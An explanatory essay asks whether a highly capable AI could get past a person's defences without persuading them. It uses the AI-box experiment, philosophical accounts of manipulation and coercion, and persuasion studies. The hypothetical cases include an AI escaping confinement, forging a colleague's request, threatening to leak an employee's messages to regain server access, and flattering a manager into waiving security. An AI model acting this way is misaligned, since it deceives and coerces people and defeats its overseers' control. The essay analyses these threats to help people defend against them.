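# Could a highly capable AI get past a person's defences without persuading them?

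## The claim and the objection it answers

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long argued over whether a very capable AI could get people to do harmful things, such as handing over money or passwords, or giving the AI freedoms that its makers meant to withhold. At first they argued about whether a powerful AI could talk its way out of a machine whose only link to the world was a text screen. Companies now run their most capable models on computers connected to the internet, so the sealed machine is now mostly a thought experiment. The broader question is how far a person's own firmness protects them when they stand between an AI and something it is trying to get.

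The usual reply to the worry that an AI could get past a person's defences is "I would just say no." The reasoning is that people are stubborn enough to reject any claim, however reasonable it sounds, and any offer, however good, and that a clever talker cannot sway someone who has already decided. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, opened his rules for a role-playing experiment with a short exchange in which a character says, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no."

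Yudkowsky answered that if an AI thought faster and better than a human, it would make the person want to let it out, and could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. A reader may reasonably doubt such a strong claim about what talk can do.

A person's sincere refusal closes some of the paths a highly capable AI could take past their defences, but the claim is that it leaves so many open that it is not worth much. Someone who relies on stubbornness assumes that the AI would have to persuade them in the way that people do. On this view, the AI could instead work like a computer-security expert breaking into a system. The expert treats the system as a collection of parts that respond to inputs in regular ways, and looks for any sequence of steps that achieves the goal. If the help desk will reset a password, for example, the expert doesn't need to guess it. The AI's possible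 paths run through the person's brain, which is also a system of parts, and through the larger system the person belongs to, which includes colleagues, devices and institutions.

### The adversary

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it slightly more strictly in *The Problem*, as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that supports Yudkowsky's work. They expect such a system to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, but one can use their definition without accepting that forecast.

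An AI counts as "highly capable" at a task here if it is better than the person it is dealing with at planning how to get the intended result and at carrying out the plan. It might still fall well short of superintelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to such rankings because they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, clever humans and then machines. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in a plain common-sense way, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that he needs no grander philosophical claim. This seems right about the ranking, but it doesn't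 answer Pinker's point about observation. That point is the more difficult one for the present argument, because a brilliant AI that knows nothing about a particular person may have no idea how to get past their defences.

The adversary must also be optimising against the person, which means searching for actions and choosing among them by how well they achieve an aim that the person would oppose. This doesn't require malice. A house that has kept out forty years of rain may not keep out a burglar who walks round it trying the windows. Game-playing programs do the same kind of search harmlessly. Bensinger and colleagues recount that, within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Such a program chooses moves by whether they lead to a won board, and its opponent's determination not to lose affects the game only through the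 moves he plays.

Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely have aims of its own, though this is disputed. The argument about refusal does not depend on that dispute. It is about how much a person's immunity to persuasion would help if an AI had an aim they would oppose.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised his experiment to test the objection on people who held it. One player plays an AI confined to a "box", and the other plays the gatekeeper, whose consent the AI needs to get out. They talk by private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resolve to refuse as firmly and as far in advance as he likes, and if he is still refusing at the end, the AI player pays him a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy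 and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, and says he had followed those for the AI player in both games.

Several of those rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI. He may not consult friends, insist on a committee, or have the AI destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. The AI player also decides the result of any test inside the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one and declare that it works. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character.

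Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would never have fallen for *that*. Contributors to *AI box*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, add that readers would conclude they need only avoid the one trick that worked. One contributor also notes that secrecy may favour the AI player, because a gatekeeper who knows the public will never see his replies may behave differently from one who expects an audience.

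The record of these games is thin and scattered across forum posts. Yudkowsky won some games as the AI and lost others. In 2013 a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and once as the gatekeeper. Someone who had read the log of the game against SoundLogic wrote that it followed the rules. Tuxedage had lost in January of that year and lost two more games in September. As far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, out of a great many games, though he later added another case. He advised gatekeepers that they ought to win by default.

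One of his readers called it "weak sauce", said that it is not that hard to say no, and offered to pay to play gatekeeper. Another remarked that there were too many would-be gatekeepers and too few people willing to play the AI.

Yudkowsky himself calls this evidence "strictly anecdotal". His opponents were not a representative sample, since his policy was to play only people who favoured boxing as a safety measure and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and endangers nobody, which should make giving in easier than it would be if the danger were real. On the other hand, the "AI" is a human with only an evening to spend, which should make the gatekeeper easier to persuade for a highly capable AI than for this player. These two distortions have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either. Perhaps the most one can conclude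 is that "I can always just say no" is a less reliable prediction about oneself than it feels, because some people who volunteered to refuse ended up agreeing.

Even a large and careful version of the experiment would neither strengthen nor weaken the wider claim, because of what counts as a win. The AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI "really, voluntarily". The player may not offer real money, make real threats, or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to some other question. Nor does the player win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanoscale factory or allows a supposedly one-way internet connection, though a real AI could obviously use either to escape. Yudkowsky grants that with lax security a real AI might escape through a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he excludes the janitor because he wanted to test a claim about talk. A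 contributor to *AI box* similarly says that a real AI might escape by some other means, but that the test is not meant to show this.

In the game, the AI player tries to win the gatekeeper's consent through conversation. That is persuasion in the everyday sense. From here on, persuasion means, more narrowly, changing what someone believes or chooses by giving them considerations that they assess and accept. Even if gatekeepers won every game, the cases of the janitor and the blueprint would still be possible. If AI players won every game, that would show that few people can resist such talk, but not that resistance is of little use to those who have it.

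### The argument in numbered form

A route is a sequence of steps an adversary could take to reach its aim. The argument against relying on refusal is as follows.

1. For most aims that concern a person, persuading that person is one route among several.
2. Resistance to persuasion blocks only the routes that run through the person's assessment of what others tell them.
3. The person cannot list the other routes, and so cannot block them all.
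4. A highly capable optimiser can find a route that is still open, and carry it out.

Therefore resistance to persuasion gives little protection against such an optimiser.

One of Tuxedage's readers compared the problem to convincing a two-year-old who hates you to eat their vegetables. The child is much less intelligent but can win through stubbornness alone. On persuasion, this supports the objector, because it is a good argument against the idea that a big enough advantage in intelligence is enough to win any argument. But parents who fail to convince the child can still grate courgette into the pasta sauce. Premise 1 is that most aims can likewise be achieved without persuasion. The exceptions are aims that consist in the person's own considered agreement, such as a sincere conversion. The AI-box game is also an exception, because only voluntary release counts under its rules.

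Premise 2 is close to true by definition, though much depends on what "resistance" includes. Someone who relies on their ability to spot bad arguments has a narrower defence than someone who has resolved never to act on anything the AI says, however good the argument.

The argument is weakest in premise 3, because a person who cannot list the routes may still be able to block them. A steel door can defeat many tricks that a householder could not name, and switching an AI off early enough would stop methods that nobody has thought of. Anyone who supports the premise has to show that the person has no such general defence available, or that the defence has gaps.

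The other side can make a mistake too. A contributor to *AI box* grants that for anything an AI might say, someone can think up a reason not to be swayed, but points out that a person actually facing the AI might still be swayed. It is easy to make the same mistake about other ways of getting past a person's defences. Someone may have an answer for every method they have imagined but none for the one the AI uses.

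Premise 4 combines the ability to find a route past a person's defences with the ability to use it. Finding a route takes information about the person and their surroundings, so Pinker's point about observation applies to this step. Using it takes access, time and often money or other people's help, so an AI might know exactly what would work and still be unable to do it.

How much protection immunity to persuasion gives depends on how likely the other routes are to succeed. Suppose that persuasion would succeed with probability *p*, and that all the other routes together would succeed with probability *q*, independently of it. An AI free to try everything then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Complete immunity to persuasion reduces this to *q*, a drop of *p*(1 − *q*). With invented figures of 50% for *p* and 90% for *q*, immunity lowers the AI's chance from 95% to 90%. If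 *q* is 5% instead, the chance falls from 52.5% to 5%, so a person who just says no removes most of the danger. If the AI gets a single attempt and picks the better option, immunity gives no protection when *q* is at least as large as *p*.

The objector and the critic can therefore agree about *p* and the arithmetic and still disagree completely. Premise 4 as worded puts *q* near 1. Someone who thinks a given AI would have only a fair chance of finding and using another route should accept a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

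### Two readings of "without persuading them"

The conclusion covers two different possibilities. The first is that an AI might influence the person's mind without giving reasons. The person still decides, and may feel that the decision is entirely their own, but they were moved by something they had not weighed and accepted. SoundLogic's account of losing to Tuxedage partly fits this description. When another reader asked whether he stood by letting the AI out, he said after some thought that he did not. He said it had lasted too long to be a momentary lapse, and suggested that the game had induced a "phase" of being willing to release the AI. His account is suggestive at most, because people also come to regret decisions that they made for reasons.

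Alternatively, the AI might reach its result without any decision by the person concerned, which this report will usually call a bypass. For example, if a janitor opens the door, the gatekeeper's convictions are never tested.

The AI-box rules allow the AI to influence a person without giving reasons, provided that the influence comes through the chat and ends in a voluntary release. The rules exclude bypasses, but outside the game an adversary can use either method. Strength of character gives some protection against unreasoned influence but none against a bypass. The two possibilities also need separate evidence. A critic who doubts that words could take over a mind may well be right, but this doesn't rule out a bypass, and finding an unlocked door doesn't show that minds are vulnerable. Psychological experiments bear on how people come to choose things without good reasons, while the evidence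 on bypasses comes from examining locks, permissions and who else holds a key.

The *AI box* thread includes a small example of getting past a person's defences without persuading him. In the version of the game discussed there, the gatekeeper has told his friends that he will type "AI DESTROYED" as soon as play begins, and the AI has time for a single line. Most contributors proposed pleas, jokes or offers of proof. One instead proposed a command to the chat server that silences everyone else in the channel, so that the gatekeeper's words would never appear. Another tried to get round this by putting the words in a departure message, but tested the idea and found that a silenced user's departure message does not appear either. The command would stop the gatekeeper's message without changing his mind. But as a third contributor pointed out, the AI would have complete power only over the chatroom,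 and only until the gatekeeper cut off the electricity.

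## Persuasion and the other ways of getting something from a person

The command that silences a chatroom works regardless of what the gatekeeper thinks. Most other ways of getting a result from someone have to change something in that person or in their situation, and we can tell the methods apart by what each one changes.

Suppose a supplier wants a clerk to pay him before anyone else. He persuades her if he points out that the contract promises payment on delivery, and she looks it up and agrees. This changes the reasons she weighs. He manipulates her if he exploits weaknesses in how she judges, usually without her noticing. He might ring late on a Friday, when she is tired, and dwell on how let down he feels, so that she gives the same reasons more weight than she should. He deceives her if he deliberately gives her a false belief, perhaps by forging her manager's approval. Her reasoning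 may still be sound, but it starts from that false belief.

Coercion and inducement change what she stands to gain or lose. The supplier coerces her if he threatens to report an old mistake of hers unless she pays, and induces her if he offers her a share of the money. He bypasses her if he logs in with her colleague's password and makes the payment himself, which changes nothing in her.

These methods can look alike. A threat gives the clerk a reason to pay, often a good one, which she may assess and accept. It differs from persuasion because the supplier creates that reason by making the threat, whereas the contract would have been a reason to pay him even if he had never mentioned it. The forged approval also gives her something to assess and accept, but it moves her only because she mistakes it for a real one.

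A useful test is whether an attempt would still work if she knew everything the supplier was doing and why. The argument from the contract would, the forgery would not, and the play on her guilt might not. Threats and bribes would also still work, since they work only if she understands them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, in which 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than other participants' did. This suggests that much of the influence depended on concealment. But people who learn that an adviser has a hidden motive may also discount its good arguments, so the figure probably doesn't measure manipulation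 alone.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each.

An influential paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. This fits the framing of medical odds. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die, and a patient may not notice the effect of the wording. The definition fits a nagging teenager badly, because he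 hides nothing. His parents know he is nagging them for a new phone, and they may buy it anyway.

Accounts of manipulation as trickery cover more than false beliefs. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can go wrong too, if someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this view deception is one kind of manipulation. Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure, which doesn't require trickery. For example, a doctor might let her patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it because refusing would be awkward.

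In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by saying that both induce a mistake, since a person who yields to pressure acts against his own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, writing the same year, doubts that any list of conditions can define manipulation. He thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another more or less closely, and that the word fits because of the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. That metaphor is close to the way a security expert looks at a system.

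Manipulation, as defined here, still means exploiting weaknesses in someone's judgement, and it usually but not always involves concealment. Nagging therefore counts as manipulation when it wears down someone's judgement. The doctor's case is close to coercion because her displeasure is a small penalty.

Philosophers often write that manipulation "bypasses" reason, but they use the word differently from this report. They mean an influence on a person who still makes the decision. Taken literally, their phrase would describe little except the popular, and probably mistaken, idea of subliminal advertising. Massimo Renzo argues nearly the opposite, that the manipulator uses the victim's ability to reason for his own ends.

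Most of these accounts also assume that a manipulator has intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. It may end up with features that exploit people's weaknesses even though no designer meant it to. Some philosophers would say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, while others don't require intention or blame designers who took too little care. For someone worried about their own defences, it is enough that the system selects a message because of its effect on them. In this sense, an AI deceives "deliberately" if it picks a statement because the listener will come to believe something false.

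### Threats, offers and force

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shaped most later work on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in simplified form. P coerces Q into not doing A when:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that, if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
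4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In the clerk's case, A is the act of holding back the payment. If she holds it back anyway, condition 5 fails and the supplier has only attempted coercion. Nozick's conditions also leave out physical force, because force doesn't work through the victim's choice. Older writers, from Thomas Aquinas onwards, generally counted force as coercion, and some recent ones still do. In this report, carrying the clerk out of the office so that someone else can use her computer counts as a bypass.

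Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart because in both, P proposes to bring about C if and only if Q does A. A robber could say "Your money or your life," but a pharmaceutical company could truthfully say the same about a life-saving drug. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without it. A threat leaves the person worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer does not.

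It can be unclear which baseline to use. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects to happen, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him. Nozick uses whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which makes this one a threat. Alan Wertheimer, a leading later theorist of coercion, asks whether the proposal would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, and whether they have any reasonable choice but to give in.

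Whether a proposal coerces someone affects whether they are to blame for what they do and whether a contract binds them. It matters less to how well resolving not to be persuaded would protect them. The clerk may find the supplier's arguments as weak as before and still pay him, to avoid a loss or to gain a share.

### Getting round someone who isn't fooled

In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act but admits him because the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal.

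The man has deceived the officer. It is harder to name what he has done to the psychiatrist, who believes nothing false and whose judgement of him is as sound as before. He has almost bypassed her, but she still has to admit him and could in principle break the rules. If the officer could admit patients himself, the man would have bypassed her completely. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of manoeuvre "heresthetic", which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". One of his examples was drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party, which can change who wins without changing anyone's vote.

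A person may therefore need protection against what an adversary does to other people. Being hard to fool didn't help the psychiatrist, because the man only had to fool the officer.

### Why "without persuading them" can be true or false

AI researchers use these words in conflicting ways. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, which works by getting round or weakening the person's capacity to reason, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Their term "rational persuasion" is close to what this report calls persuasion. They distinguish coercion from manipulation, but a threat still counts as persuasion under their definition because it is aimed at changing behaviour.

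*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) instead treats persuasion as a kind of manipulation. The paper considers an AI that pursues its own goals inside the company that built it, and uses "manipulation" for any attempt by the AI to sway employees towards outcomes that are good for it and bad for them or the company. It divides manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception. Incentives can be positive (inducement) or negative (coercion), and persuasion can be rational or can exploit biases. By this definition, an employee whom the AI convinces that it deserves its freedom would be the victim of a manipulation attack, even if she sincerely believes she is doing right.

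In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) study how AI agents influence one another. They distinguish persuasion, deception and coercion by how each changes the target's decision. A persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, a deceiver supplies false premises, and a coercer makes threats and imposes penalties. They have no separate category for manipulation, and count social pressure as a technique of persuasion.

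Much of the disagreement arises because the groups use the words for different purposes. Smith, Guo and colleagues instruct an agent to use one method at a time, so they need methods that don't overlap. Akbulut and colleagues measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after a conversation, and call this "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative remarks can cause the change.

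The table shows which methods count as persuasion under each definition.

| Method | Akbulut and colleagues | Dassanayake and colleagues | Smith, Guo and colleagues | Narrow sense used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Threat | Yes, as worded | No | No | No |
| Use of a stolen password | No | No | No | No |

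If an AI gets someone's password by lying to them, it has persuaded them under the widest definition of persuasion, but under the other definitions it has got past them without persuasion. Under the widest definition, only a bypass or something close to it counts as getting past a person without persuading them. Under the narrow definition, lies, threats, bribes and manipulation count too.

The narrow sense of "persuasion" is useful because it separates methods that need different defences, but a reader may suspect that it makes the argument too easy to win. People who say "I would just say no" probably mean that they would refuse whatever the AI said, including lies and flattery, and it would be unfair to refute them by redefining a word. So each method has to be tested against both a resolve not to be argued into anything and the stricter resolve never to do what the AI asks.

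### Five cases near the boundaries

The set-up screen for an office AI system has a box, ticked by default, that allows the system to send data outside the company. The administrator leaves it ticked and clicks "next". *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a scholarly collection, includes default settings among the technologies that raise the question of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues would call this a nudge, a change in how someone's choices are laid out, and they distinguish nudges from manipulation.

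Defenders of nudges point out that the box has to start either ticked or unticked, so some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The ticked box is manipulation if whoever set it was relying on the administrator's inertia, and a bypass if she never sees it. Neither kind of resolve would help her, because nobody has asked her for anything, so she would need to be in the habit of reading the settings.

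**A forged message from a colleague.** An AI writes to an engineer in the name of someone on his team and asks for a file. This is deception, though on the widest definition it is also persuasion, because the engineer assesses the request and accepts it. His reasoning may be faultless, since colleagues often ask for files, but he is wrong about who is asking. Even if he had resolved never to do anything an AI asks, he wouldn't realise that the resolution applied here. Refusing all requests would protect him from this one but prevent him from doing his job, so it would be more useful to phone the colleague and check.

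An AI threatens to publish an employee's private messages unless he restores its access to the company's servers. This is coercion by any of the definitions above. The case would be less clear if the AI had been doing the employee's reports as a favour and threatened only to stop. That would leave him worse off than he expected, but perhaps no worse off than he is entitled to be.

Resolving not to let the AI argue him into anything doesn't protect him from its threat to publish the messages, because he can think the demand outrageous and still give in. The stricter resolve does keep the AI from getting its access, but he has to stick to it knowing that the AI may publish the messages.

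An AI flatters a manager by telling her that she is the only person in the building who thinks for herself and that the others hide behind the security policy. If the pleasure of hearing this leads her to waive the policy, the AI has manipulated her. Smith, Eslami and colleagues treat flattery as a manipulative tactic, along with false scarcity and appeals to authority. But the compliment may be true, and she may recognise it as a compliment. Cohen thinks that much ordinary charm is manipulation and that there is usually nothing wrong with it.

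A firm rule about the policy would protect her if she kept to it. Pride in being hard to persuade might make her more vulnerable to the flattery, because she could waive the policy to prove her independence and feel that she had resisted pressure from her colleagues.

**A true but selective set of facts.** A buyer asks an AI whether a supplier is reliable. The AI lists nine deliveries that came on time and leaves out three that never came. Smith, Guo and colleagues define deception by false inputs, so they would seem to count this as persuasion. Dassanayake and colleagues call it implicit deception. Under the definition used here, it is deception if the AI chose the facts to make the buyer wrongly believe that the supplier is reliable. If she knows she is hearing one side, as a jury does when a barrister speaks, it may be only persuasion.

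Selective facts are hard to keep out of even an experiment on manipulation. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the AI, and the cards favoured one option. The study therefore compares talking to a one-sided AI with reading one-sided information, rather than with reading balanced information.

If the buyer has only resolved to reject bad arguments, she can check every delivery on the list and find nothing wrong. If she refuses to act on anything the AI tells her, the list can't mislead her, but she still doesn't know whether the supplier is reliable. She would have to ask the warehouse to learn about the deliveries missing from the list.

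## What a refusal to be persuaded protects

"I would just say no" could describe a buyer who checks each of an AI's claims, a buyer who won't act on anything it tells her, or someone who never opens the chat window. These policies protect against different things and have different drawbacks.

### Three ways to refuse

Suppose a water company uses an AI to plan its maintenance, and the AI is trying to get remote control of the valves. The company wants people to operate the valves, but one of its engineers can give the AI control.

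She could judge each of the AI's arguments on its merits. She would then reject the arguments she can see are bad and let good ones change her mind, which is useful if the AI is right that a pump is about to fail. But if the AI is better at arguing than she is at checking, it can give her an argument she finds no fault with, even when the conclusion is false.

Bayes' rule gives her a reason to be wary of such a case. When she hears an argument for handing over control, she should multiply her odds that doing so is wise by the probability of hearing an argument this good if it is wise, divided by the probability of hearing one if it isn't. If those probabilities are 90% and 30%, her odds should triple. If the AI could produce an equally good argument either way, the probabilities are equal and her odds shouldn't change. So it can be reasonable to ignore an argument that one can't answer. But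 she then learns nothing from the AI's arguments on this question, even when it is right.

Alternatively, she could decide in advance never to hand over the valves. She can then listen to the AI, admit that she has no answer and still refuse. If she keeps to this, good arguments, bad arguments, threats and bribes will all fail. But she will also refuse when she ought to agree, for example during a flood at night when nobody can reach the valves by road.

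Her rule also applies only when she recognises that she is handing over control. The AI might ask her to run a script that opens the valves on a schedule, or advise her to open one herself. She would have to decide whether that counts as handing over control, and the AI could argue about that too. A broader rule would leave less to argue about but forbid more of the useful work the company bought the AI to do.

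Finally, she could refuse to listen at all. Nothing the AI writes could then affect her, including lies and flattery she would not have noticed, but she would lose all its help. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that few people in demanding jobs will give up that help. It predicts that those who distrust very capable AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them.

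In the essay's example, an AI tries to make a politician believe that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the false claim arrives among a lot of good advice. His chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all seem to support it, but all trace back in some way to the AI.

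If this politician had stopped reading the AI's messages, he would still have heard about the adviser from his chief of staff. The story is invented and set in a world where nobody has taken precautions and AI influences nearly everything he reads. In a workplace like that, refusing to listen to the AI would mean refusing to listen to his colleagues. According to the essay, such an AI could probably get most people to do something slightly crazy, but it probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

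### How well people resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made the best-known case that people are hard to fool. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviewed evidence from psychology and social science and concluded that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems. He calls this "open vigilance" in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. According to a summary by an interviewer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier argues in the book that mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are much too hard to influence.

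This supports the objector, though much of it concerns one message sent to many people. An AI in conversation can answer each listener's private doubts, which a preacher can't do. Mercier also says that overcoming people's resistance takes trust built over a long time, clearly demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. An AI that had given the engineer good advice for two years would already have the first two. According to Harkness (2020), writing for the website UnHerd, Mercier accepts that our intuitions about whom to trust evolved in a world where people got to know one another face to face over years. A *Book Review* on the blog Traditions of Conflict agrees with him that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work.

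*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

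The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by about 8 points. After two four-hour practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of them returned and moved people by about 10 points. The AI moved people by about 14 points across these experiments. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

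The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When researchers limited it to replies of about 55 words and delayed each by a minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The people it talked to were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Judging each argument on its merits may therefore offer little protection. The results also suggest that making the AI write less and more slowly could protect people without relying on their willpower.

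On the other hand, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The fading matters less if the adversary needs only one act. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later, but the charity had already received the money. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller act than handing over control of a waterworks' valves.

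People do better when they can check what they are told against their own knowledge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them had a chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

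Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Those two figures overstate the persuaders' effect, because people who took the quiz alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. People scored 70% alone, 62% with a deceptive human and 55% with a deceptive Claude. Liu and colleagues call all of this persuasion, but steering someone to an answer you know is false is deception in the sense used here.

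Quiz takers also learned from experience. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came from the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Someone counted as having seen through Claude if they stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this first happened and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Seeing through a human persuader made no significant difference. The drop for Claude fits Mercier's account, in which people adjust their trust to the speaker's record. But quiz takers could do this only because they knew some of the answers. The engineer couldn't do the same with an AI that lied only about things she couldn't check.

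Warnings can also make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants talked with a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that such models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Unwarned participants moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction, and the notice reduced this shift by about 48%. In the second experiment, telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), acting out the training of a language model also made participants less susceptible to persuasive AI.

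None of these studies tested people who were both forewarned and determined to refuse. Orchinik and Rand warned people but did not ask them to hold out, and the people who talked to the AI in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues did not know whether their partner was an AI. They had also volunteered for a conversation, so the samples leave out anyone who refuses to listen. The AI-box games did include people determined to refuse, but there were too few games, and too much about them is secret, to estimate a rate.

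The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give people £50 that they lose if they press a button, have half of them commit in advance never to press it, and let an AI spend an hour trying to persuade everyone to press it. Most of the committed group would probably keep their money. People lose nothing by moving ten points on an opinion scale, but pressing the button would break a clear rule for no obvious gain. So the objector can accept every result above and still believe he would refuse.

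### Five routes with numbers

Suppose he is right about persuasion, and that the AI would persuade the engineer with probability 0.30 if she had no special resistance. It could also forge an order from her manager, threaten her, bribe a colleague or steal a password. Each of these four routes would succeed with probability 0.10, independently of the rest. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

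If the AI can try all five routes, it fails only if every one of them fails, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or 54%. If the engineer becomes perfectly resistant to persuasion, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, a reduction of a little over a third.

If each of the other routes instead succeeds with probability 0.01, the AI's chance of success is 33% without her resistance and 4% with it, so resisting removes nearly nine-tenths of the danger. Persuasion is equally strong in both cases. Her resistance protects her by different amounts because the other routes' chances of success differ, and she can't learn those chances from evidence about how persuasive AI is.

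The number of other routes matters as much as each one's chance of working. A hundred independent routes, each with a 1% chance, would give the AI a 63% chance of success even if nobody could persuade her of anything. It therefore matters whether she can list the routes, because many unlikely ones she has never thought of could add up to more than the four she knows about.

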